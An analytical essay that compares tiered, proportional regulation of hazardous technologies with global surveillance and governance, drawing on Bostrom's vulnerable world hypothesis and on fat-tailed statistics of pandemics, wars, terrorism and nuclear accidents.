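# Tiered and proportional governance of hazardous technologies compared with global preventive control

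## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the two kinds of response

States try to limit the harm from hazardous technologies through laws, licences, standards and treaties. A faulty heater can burn down a house, a leak from a chemical plant can kill thousands, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill a large part of humanity. The rules mostly get stricter as the danger grows. Some writers, many of them philosophers, ask whether such rules would be enough for the most dangerous inventions, or whether safety would require watching everyone and giving some authority the power to stop anyone.

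The best-known case for taking the second possibility seriously is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a precise form to an older worry. Bertrand Russell arguably voiced a version of it in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

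### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and nobody can put it back once it is drawn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that invariably or by default brings down the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Nuclear weapons turned out gray because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but no physicist of the early 1930s could have known that.

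The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's fuller wording, continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

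1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems among states when vital security interests are at stake.
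3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

This anarchy is a matter of degree, and it exists among individuals as well as among states. States forbid murder but do not prevent every murder, which is tolerable as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

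Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression was much milder than this, since it cut world output by no more than about 15 per cent and most of the loss was temporary. Bostrom mentions the option of setting the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower one because he wanted the point at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He supposes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on this scale.

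Black balls could do their damage in different ways, and Bostrom sorts the resulting vulnerabilities into four types.

- **Type-1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, acting singly or in small groups, will very probably bring about devastation.
- **Type-2a:** powerful actors, usually states, gain both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them, as they would if whichever side fired its nuclear missiles first could expect to escape retaliation.
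- **Type-2b:** a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, as it might if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden danger, so that well-meaning people who have weighed the risks go ahead and destroy civilization by accident.

### Why Bostrom settles on policing and global governance

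Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two.

Bostrom thinks that halting technology altogether is unrealistic, because it would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere, and that it would itself be catastrophic if it succeeded. He does favour slowing particular lines of work, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective technologies such as disease monitoring. This policy, which he calls differential technological development, delays the danger but is not a lasting solution where destruction keeps its advantage over defence.

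Changing people's motives may reduce the risk only slightly, partly because the number of attackers needed to cause devastation could vary so widely. Suppose a new technology lets one person kill at least a million people, and the true figure is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching the 15 per cent death threshold would then take anything from over a thousand attackers down to one. Halving the number of willing attackers averts devastation only if the number needed lies between half the old total and the whole of it. On a logarithmic scale, that interval covers about a tenth of a thousandfold range (log 2 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 0.10) and about a twentieth of a millionfold range. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

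He also considers several narrower measures. Secrecy fails once somebody rediscovers the secret. Controlling materials and instruments is, he writes, "a great way to mitigate some kinds of (gray-ball) threats", but it is useless if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Caution by one laboratory or government achieves little if others press on. Bostrom rejects all of these as *general* solutions, which would have to work whatever came out of the urn, a demanding standard that even a measure that stopped nine black balls in ten would fail.

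Preventive policing and effective global governance would close the two governance gaps. Preventive policing, in the extreme form Bostrom has in mind, would let a state intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", every citizen wears a device with cameras and microphones. Effective global governance would compel states to cooperate even where they had strong reasons to defect. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a later essay for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, describes this as a world order with a single decision-making entity. That entity could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation among states. Bostrom and van der Merwe take no position on which is best.

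Policing is aimed mainly at Type-1 vulnerabilities and global governance at Type-2a. Type-2b needs governance more than surveillance. Emissions, for example, build up slowly, and the authorities can penalize polluters after the fact. Some cases need both policing and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would expose all the others. Neither remedy fits Type-0 well. Bostrom defines it as a case in which the key actors would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, so a world authority that made the same miscalculation would also approve the fatal experiment.

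Both remedies, surveillance of everyone and a world authority able to stop any actor, are forms of global preventive control and would be set up before the harm occurs. This timing matters a good deal to Bostrom, who thinks a society that waits until it can see the black ball may have waited too long. A surveillance system on this scale would take many years to build, and states can spend decades negotiating a treaty, but the warning before a Type-1 attack might be hours or days.

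### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom's claims are more modest than the recommendation readers often take them to be. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He holds that the prospect of black balls gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, roughly proportional in strength to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. Among those reasons, he names the risks that despots could become safe from rebellion and that a world government could become a single point of failure. In a stage interview at the TED conference, Anderson and Bostrom's *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), he stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both surveillance and global governance.

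The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the drawbacks of stronger governance, on the grounds that they were already well known. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. He also doubted the factual premise, since he had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. The objection about drawbacks seems right, and it applies to anyone who wants to turn Bostrom's conditional argument into a policy. The missing data are a weaker objection, because a black ball would be a break with the record, and even a flat trend up to 2018 could not rule one out.

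Readers disagree about whether Bostrom advocates global surveillance. An essay on the EA Forum, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, attacked him for proposing a global surveillance state, and commenters objected that he had only analysed one. The essay's author conceded some loose wording but pointed to the policy summary at the start of the paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Both sides have a case, because Bostrom's statement is conditional and leaves open whether such a capacity is desirable.

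In the same exchange, the author argued that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered pathogen without any surveillance. A commenter answered that if they could, the pathogen would not be a black ball, since a black ball by definition devastates civilization under present conditions. The commenter is correct, but if lesser measures fail against black balls by definition, their failure is no evidence about any actual technology. One still has to find out whether a given pathogen, weapon or AI system is a black ball or only a very dark gray one.

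The answer may also change over time. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters as well as on the laws of physics. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He treats the two as ends of a continuum.

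### The tiered alternative

Nielsen writes that for most of his life he assumed the world was friendly and that society should pursue science aggressively, restricting only the obviously harmful applications. It might ban leaded petrol or asbestos, but never the basic research behind them. He now doubts that this approach can work forever. A tiered regime applies such local restrictions more systematically, sorting activities into classes and imposing stricter duties on the more dangerous ones.

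Driving is a familiar example of tiered governance. In many countries anyone may ride a bicycle, but a car driver must pass a test, a lorry driver must pass a harder one, and the driver of a petrol tanker also needs special training. The rules are roughly proportional, in that the burden rises with expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possibilities). They hold road deaths to a level the public will tolerate, with restrictions it will accept, but they do not eliminate deaths and were not designed to. When a crash exposes a weakness, the legislature can change the rules.

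Bostrom grants that targeted interventions give "partial protection", and his examples come mostly from biology: licences to discourage amateur genetic engineering, and background checks on staff in certain laboratories. The United States already has similar checks, requiring institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess the suitability of employees with access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. Screening can work here because a new technique may be usable only by a small group of specialists for the first few years. Reducing the apocalyptic residual across the whole world would not work. Bostrom would also like a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, so that laboratories need not own the machines. In the TED interview he suggested four or five such places in the world, which would serve as choke points where the authorities could watch or halt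 a dangerous activity because nobody could do it without going through them.

He advises governments to begin with partial measures like these, but cautions that they cover "only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". The American vetting scheme, for example, has no worldwide counterpart, so a malicious researcher can look for a country with laxer rules. It also concentrates on samples of microorganisms, although biological information and technology are increasingly the greater worry.

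Tiers also depend on foresight, because a regulator can put an activity in the right class only if its danger is apparent in advance. In the original urn, the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), goes further and proposes a map of possible technologies and their dependence on one another, detailed enough to locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. The idea is somewhat plausible because new technologies grow out of older ones through many explicable steps. But the working methods he cites are for tasks such as ranking options in the aerospace industry, and he admits that a comprehensive map is far off. For now, a regulator can expect hints about the worst inventions but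 also some bad surprises.

The two approaches differ on when partial protection is enough. It is often enough for gray balls, because a society that suffers a disaster survives and can tighten the rule that failed, but a black ball may allow no second attempt. Global preventive control would also give only partial protection, because monitors can miss a plotter and a world authority can misjudge a risk. Bostrom claims only that policing and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

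## From graded harm to graded control: the argument and its conditions

Partial protection is worth having when it prevents more harm than it costs. The case for tiered regimes starts from there, and in numbered form it runs as follows:

1. Hazardous technologies differ by many orders of magnitude in the harm they can do, from a burnt kitchen to the deaths of billions.
2. Control costs money, restricts liberty and sacrifices some of a technology's benefits, and stricter control costs more.
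3. A stricter control is worth imposing only if the extra harm it prevents exceeds the extra cost.
4. Control should therefore be strict where the expected harm is great and light where it is small.

This argument leaves open how strict the top tier should be. A supporter of global surveillance can accept all four steps and add that some inventions belong in a tier where only such surveillance would work. Ćirković reads Bostrom in roughly this way, as proposing measures whose potential for totalitarian abuse grows in proportion to the threat. The two camps disagree about whether lesser measures can stop the worst hazards, and whether a state can apply its harshest measures to those hazards alone.

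### A model with three hazards

The expected harm from a technology in a given year is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

An "attempt" here is any occasion on which harm could occur, so a careless delivery counts as well as an attack. Regulators can act on each quantity. Screening and punishment reduce the number of attempts, control of materials makes success less likely, and vaccines or shelters limit the harm when an attempt succeeds.

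Suppose a country faces three hazards, with these invented figures:

| Hazard | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Serious | 100 | 10% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Extreme | 10 | 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

For each hazard the country can choose one of three controls. Light control costs $2 million a year and prevents half the harm, medium control costs $100 million and prevents 90 per cent, and strict control costs $5 billion and prevents 99 per cent. Adding the cost of control to the harm that remains gives the yearly total:

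| Hazard | Light | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $7 million | $101 million | $5.0 billion |
| Serious | $502 million | $200 million | $5.0 billion |
| Extreme | $50.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| All three under one rule | $50.5 billion | $10.4 billion | $16.0 billion |

If the country must apply one rule to all three hazards, medium control is the cheapest, at $10.4 billion. With tiers, it can apply light control to the minor hazard, medium to the serious one and strict to the extreme one, for a total of $6.2 billion. Almost all the saving over uniform medium control comes from controlling the extreme hazard more strictly. The tiers also save $9.8 billion compared with uniform strict control, entirely because they control the two lesser hazards less strictly.

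### How moderate harm and moderate difficulty can each be fatal

The product can be enormous even if some of its factors look modest. Bostrom makes this point about Type-1 vulnerabilities, which individuals or small groups could exploit. He argues that such a vulnerability can arise when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or when extreme harm is only moderately easy to cause. He counts the loss of a city as moderate harm.

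Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history of 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In this version, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. One person still could not ruin civilization, because it would be very hard to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people, without needing to coordinate, would each destroy at least one city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. The first attack would also give other people the idea.

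A rough calculation supports him. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to do such a thing and impossible to deter. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. To reach his threshold for the devastation of civilization, 1.2 billion deaths, they would have to kill an average of 150,000 people each, far fewer than live in a large city.

Bostrom then makes the bomb harder to build. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team instead spends the year making a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. He expects civilization to last only a few years in that case.

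In the model, the two cases differ in how much harm a single success does. Suppose that in each case twenty groups a year make an attempt, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, so that on average one succeeds every year. If a small bomb kills 50,000 people, about 50,000 people die each year in "moderately easy nukes", which is horrifying but survivable. In "bio-doom", one success is enough to devastate civilization, and the chance of at least one is 64 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent within three years.

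### The average when the harm is uncertain

For a new technology, nobody knows the harm per success in advance. Bostrom's rough prior, from which he worked out how little it would help to halve the number of willing attackers, also gives an average harm. Its five equally likely death tolls for a single attacker rise in tenfold steps from a million to a billion and end with everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the mean in millions is

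(1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 8,000) ÷ 5 ≈ 1,822

or about 1.8 billion deaths. The top case supplies 88 per cent of that figure, and the three lowest cases together supply about 1 per cent. A regulator who chose a tier by looking at the middle outcome, a hundred million deaths, would underrate the technology eighteenfold.

So the average harm can still be large even though harm comes in degrees. The prior is a judgment, not based on data, and a reader may well think that a one-in-five chance of everyone dying is far too high. If that chance were only 1 per cent, with the rest shared equally among the other four outcomes, the mean would fall to about 355 million and the top case would account for less than a quarter of it. But the top case contributes more to the mean than the other four combined at any probability above about 3.4 per cent, so a sceptic has to be fairly confident before setting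 it aside.

This does not refute the argument for graded control, since a proportional rule, correctly applied, would put such a technology in the strictest tier because of its average harm. Whether the controls in that tier could contain it is a separate question.

### Five conditions for a tiered regime

The model suggests what a tiered regime needs in order to work:

1. Regulators can classify the hazard before anyone uses it. Otherwise they have no estimate of the harm and cannot tell which tier applies.
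2. A choke point exists, so that regulators can make success unlikely by controlling one scarce material, machine, service or skill.
3. The authorities can police the top tier without watching everyone below it. If they cannot, the whole population bears the cost of strict control and the saving from tiers disappears.
4. Penalties deter most of the people who could do harm, which keeps attempts few enough for the police and inspectors to handle.
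5. Regulators can correct their mistakes before the damage becomes irreparable.

A regime can sometimes work without one of these conditions if another is firmly met. A reliable choke point, for example, stops people whom no penalty would deter. "Easy nukes" is a useful test because it makes nearly all of the conditions hard to meet.

**Classification.** Physicists of the early 1930s would have put their own subject in the lowest hazard tier. Lord Rutherford called useful nuclear energy "moonshine", and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after a newspaper report of the remark annoyed him. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, yet Nielsen recounts that he declared the atomic bomb would never go off. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where nuclear weapons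 are easy to make, Szilard would see the danger himself but could not safely tell anyone. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret. Bostrom imagines the government closing the physics departments without giving a reason, but the expelled students would try to work it out, and some would guess correctly.

Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies to help with classification. He answers the objection that the task is too complex by arguing that experts have often declared feats impossible shortly before someone achieved them. He also compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who finds the fault without knowing the specification of every part. The comparison seems weak, because a mechanic has seen the same model break down before, and nobody has experience of inventions that end civilizations. A published map would also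 repeat Szilard's dilemma on a larger scale, since anyone looking for a black ball could use it as a guide.

A real nuclear bomb and the hypothetical one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario could destroy the same city, but states can govern the real one largely because plutonium is scarce. The easy bomb has no such choke point. Bostrom suggests that a government might ban glassmaking and confiscate windows, but glass fragments would remain in the landscape for a long time, and giving up metal would mean giving up civilization. The weapons designer Ted Taylor, in an interview with the writer John McPhee that Nielsen quotes, said that a crude bomb could be made from plutonium oxide, high explosives and a few things from a hardware shop. No easy way of making the plutonium oxide is known, and states control its distribution by treaty. Energy is no obstacle. Nielsen calculates that the energy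 in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at the wholesale price of electricity, and that a mass-produced American thermonuclear bomb costs less than that per kiloton.

In Bostrom's scenario, policing only the top tier would be the same as universal surveillance, because any inventive student could work out how to make a nuclear bomb and the tier would therefore include almost everyone. He describes enforcement through paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring.

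Biology may be more favourable, depending on how many difficult steps lie between an idea and a release. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of independent steps in which powerful actors are rare but more likely to succeed at each step. It finds that a powerful actor is the most likely source of an attack when the chain is long, but that weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as it gets shorter. For example, if there are a hundred weak actors for every powerful one, and a weak actor has a 50 per cent chance of success at each step while a powerful one has 95 per cent, the powerful actor is about six times as likely to be the source of a ten-step attack as all hundred weak ones together, but the weak ones are about 28 times as likely to be the source of a two-step attack.

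Montague (2023) disputes the emphasis on weak actors. He argues that a biological agent with very high consequences would require a research and development programme with a large, recognizable footprint, so governments should concentrate on gathering intelligence about such programmes. If he is right, they could police the top tier without watching every student and hobbyist. Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors make up most of the danger, but in their model this happens only once few steps remain. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Montague's advice suits cases where many steps remain, and a government that follows it would need to notice when new tools had reduced them to a few.

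Most people who could build an easy bomb would never do it, and fear of punishment would restrain many of the others. In ordinary regulation that is enough, because the few who remain can do only limited damage. Here, the 8,000 people in the earlier calculation are those whom punishment would not deter.

**Correction.** The destruction of the first few cities would be an unmistakable warning, and Bostrom expects that governments could then find the political will for extreme measures, but they would have no good options. In his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under threat of execution for possessing forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb, but the knowledge of how to make one survives and endangers whoever rebuilds.

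In "bio-doom" the first success is the catastrophe, so correction has to come from failed attempts and near misses. Partial control would still give people more time. If each of the twenty groups has a 5 per cent chance of success per year, a licensing scheme that cut that chance by nine-tenths would lower the total yearly risk from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the risk over a decade would still be 63 per cent. A scheme that cut each group's chance by 99 per cent would lower the ten-year risk to about 10 per cent. A regulator would regard either scheme as a triumph if the hazard were a small bomb, but against a black ball even the better scheme would only improve the odds of surviving until a more lasting solution is ready.

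### How many people would do it?

All these calculations depend on the size of the apocalyptic residual, which nobody has measured. Bostrom assumes one in a million, which he calls plausible. In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) agree with him about individuals, and think it almost certain that at least a handful of the 8 billion people alive want to end the world. They are more hopeful about groups. Harm on that scale is at present much harder for one person to do than for several, but in most cases all the members of a group would have to share the motive, and few ideologies could supply it. The three they find most plausible are the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, an environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease, and a philosophy that would end all life in order to end suffering.

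Even groups with these motives have had limited aims or limited success. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill everyone else and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring on the apocalypse, sought biological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

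That is reassuring about the present for "bio-doom", which takes a team of five, but not for "easy nukes", where one person is enough. Kallenborn and Ackerman also use a higher threshold than Bostrom, counting only human extinction, a global collapse of civilization or something very close to either, so their estimate does not apply directly to an attack that kills 15 per cent of humanity. They acknowledge that advances in biotechnology are lowering the skill an attacker needs, which would weaken the protection that comes from having to recruit like-minded helpers.

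Others doubt that small actors are becoming more dangerous at all. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief who steals a bomb pays for neither the weapon nor the team. The objection is fair, but it also supports guarding bombs, which is a tiered measure.

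Hanson worried more generally that policy made with extreme and unlikely scenarios in mind may turn out badly, citing the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. One reply, based on Bostrom's prior, is that ignoring extreme cases may mean ignoring most of the expected harm. But Hanson adds that extreme scenarios also count against stronger governance, and this reply does not address that point.

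### Shrinking the residual and strengthening defences

The controls may also affect the size of the residual. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism drives a significant fraction of would-be destroyers to their views. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. In the model's terms, stricter control would lower the probability of success but raise the number of attempts. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have embittered. Bostrom objects that for some black balls a single remaining attacker is enough. Ćirković replies that a smaller residual still buys time, and that even a Type-1 attack probably requires some minimum number of people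 working together.

The feedback between surveillance and radicalization is worth taking seriously, but Ćirković's main illustration of it is a novel, and the real cases fit poorly because they arose in democracies. Aum Shinrikyo ran candidates for the Japanese parliament before it turned to violence. Ted Kaczynski was an American mail bomber who wanted to destroy industrial civilization, and Pentti Linkola was a Finnish writer who said he would sacrifice himself if millions died as a result. Totalitarianism may add to the residual, but it clearly does not account for all of it.

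Nielsen looks for remedies in economic incentives. Markets undersupply safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, and one standard correction is to tax the source of the harm. He raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", comparable in some ways to a carbon tax. Such a tax would be proportional because it would rise with the danger. It would influence companies that weigh costs against profits, but it would not deter someone who wanted to destroy the world.

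Better defences would reduce the harm from each successful attack, whatever the attacker's motives. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether light regulation combined with faster development of defensive technology could avert catastrophe. It argues that in a lightly regulated world the threat of mutual destruction would not deter attackers, so society would need a working defence against each offensive technology.

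The price of defences matters a good deal. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* suggests that an antidote to a virus costing $5 per infection might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. On this view, rapid progress is fairly safe if cheap antidotes arrive together with the dangers. A commenter replied that inventing a defence is not enough, because civilization could fall before the defence is in use worldwide. Far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, as the commenter granted, and that favours the defenders. But an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while the defenders have to get the vaccine or mask to nearly everyone.

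## Fat-tailed harm and what it does to averages and tiers

Bostrom's prior for the damage a single attacker could do was guesswork, but most of its average came from the worst case. Similarly, in the records of several real hazards, most events are small and a few enormous ones account for much of the total harm, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Tiered regimes have to sort activities by expected harm, and fat tails make this difficult because past experience is a poor guide to an average that depends on the rarest events.

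### Power laws and their averages

The usual model of a fat tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution. Let X be the size of an event and m the smallest size that counts. The probability that an event is larger than x is then

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α, called the tail index, determines how quickly large events become rare. Each time x grows tenfold, the probability of exceeding it falls by a factor of 100 if α is 2, 10 if α is 1, and about 3 if α is 0.5.

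If α is above 1, the mean is αm/(α − 1). At α = 1 the mean is infinite, because every tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to it and the ranges never end. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before. Real harm has an upper limit, since a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, and this limit makes the mean finite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, nonetheless defend infinite-mean models, which often fit loss records better than the alternatives. They warn that adding a limit can give unstable or even misleading results.

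Suppose, for example, that every accident of a certain kind kills at least 10 people, and count any accident beyond 8 billion deaths as killing exactly 8 billion. The mean is 10 plus the integral of (10/x)^α from 10 to 8 billion, which gives these figures:

| Tail index α | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Share of mean from accidents killing under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 8 billion | Everyone |
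|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 215 | 21% | 32% | 42% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 566,000 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 49% | 50% |

Across the rows, the median rises only from 14 deaths to 40, while the mean rises from 20 to 566,000. At α = 1, each full tenfold range of death tolls contributes about 23 deaths to the mean. At α = 0.5, half of the mean comes from accidents that kill everyone, although only one accident in 28,000 does so.

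A regulator in the last of these worlds could easily misjudge the average harm from the accident record. Accidents with more than a million deaths supply over 99 per cent of the mean, but there is a 73 per cent chance that a record of 100 accidents includes none that large. The mean also depends on how the upper limit is treated. At α = 0.5, it halves to 283,000 deaths if accidents with more than 8 billion deaths cannot happen, instead of counting as 8 billion.

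Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the effect with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the present average of about 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people, then a giant who sharply raised the average.

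### Measured tails

The record of pandemics is long but contains few large events. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They estimated a tail index of roughly 0.6 from the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, which would make the mean infinite if populations had no limit. When they allowed for the size of the world population, they got a mean of 7 million deaths, over 40 per cent more than the simple mean. The tail index is uncertain, though, and the boundary at which the mean becomes finite is only a little more than one standard error from their estimate.

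Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits them equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, and the mean is always finite. Corral's simulated log-normal data passed the same tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as signs of a power law. The power law was a competitive fit only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its index kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as expected if the true curve were log-normal.

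His objection is sound, but it gives a health ministry little reassurance. With deaths capped at 7.7 billion, Corral's fitted curve implies an average of roughly 14 million deaths per epidemic, double Cirillo and Taleb's figure. More than four-fifths of that average comes from epidemics that kill over 100 million people. A distribution can have a finite mean even when most of the expected harm is far out in the tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied four centuries of epidemics and also found that the probability of extreme epidemics declines slowly as intensity increases.

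War deaths appear to be at least as fat-tailed. Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and fitted a power law to those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. His exponent of 1.53 describes the density curve and corresponds to α = 0.53. If the risk stays constant over time, his model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed a broader set of 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. They concluded that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average.

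Both studies bear on a dispute about the "long peace", the idea that great wars have become less likely since 1945. Clauset counts a war as large if it caused more than about 26,600 battle deaths. Such wars began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. Yet when he simulated history with a constant risk of war, most runs contained a period at least as quiet. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it counted as statistical evidence of a change. Clauset accepts that the world may have become safer, but says that any change cannot have been dramatic. By the same reasoning, if a treaty halved the rate of large wars, it might take more than a century to detect the effect statistically.

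Terrorism has a thinner tail. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For attacks with ten or more deaths, their estimate corresponds to α = 1.4, so the mean is finite, at 35 deaths. Attacks that kill more than 1,000 people account for about 16 per cent of that mean. They estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 during the period, so the attack was not an outlier. They could not rule out a log-normal or another thinner-tailed curve. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned how best to model such rare events and whether attacks are independent.

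The index of 1.4 fits the view that small groups have seldom managed enormous harm. But the attacks in the database mostly involved explosives, guns, fire and knives, whose effects end where they are used. Applying the same index to a pathogen that spreads by itself would be a mistake.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 nuclear power accidents since 1946 and expressed the damage in dollars, valuing each death at $6 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total damage. For accidents after 1980 that cost $20 million or more, they estimated α at about 0.55. They put the average loss at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and at about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly. Insurers protect themselves from this uncertainty by capping what they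 will pay, which leaves the rest to governments and the public.

Shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail grew much heavier. Wheatley and his co-authors suspect that safety reforms suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones, though they acknowledge that operators may also have begun to report more small accidents. They also found that the four largest releases of radiation were bigger than even a power law would predict. They call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond some threshold one failure sets off another until the accident runs out of control.

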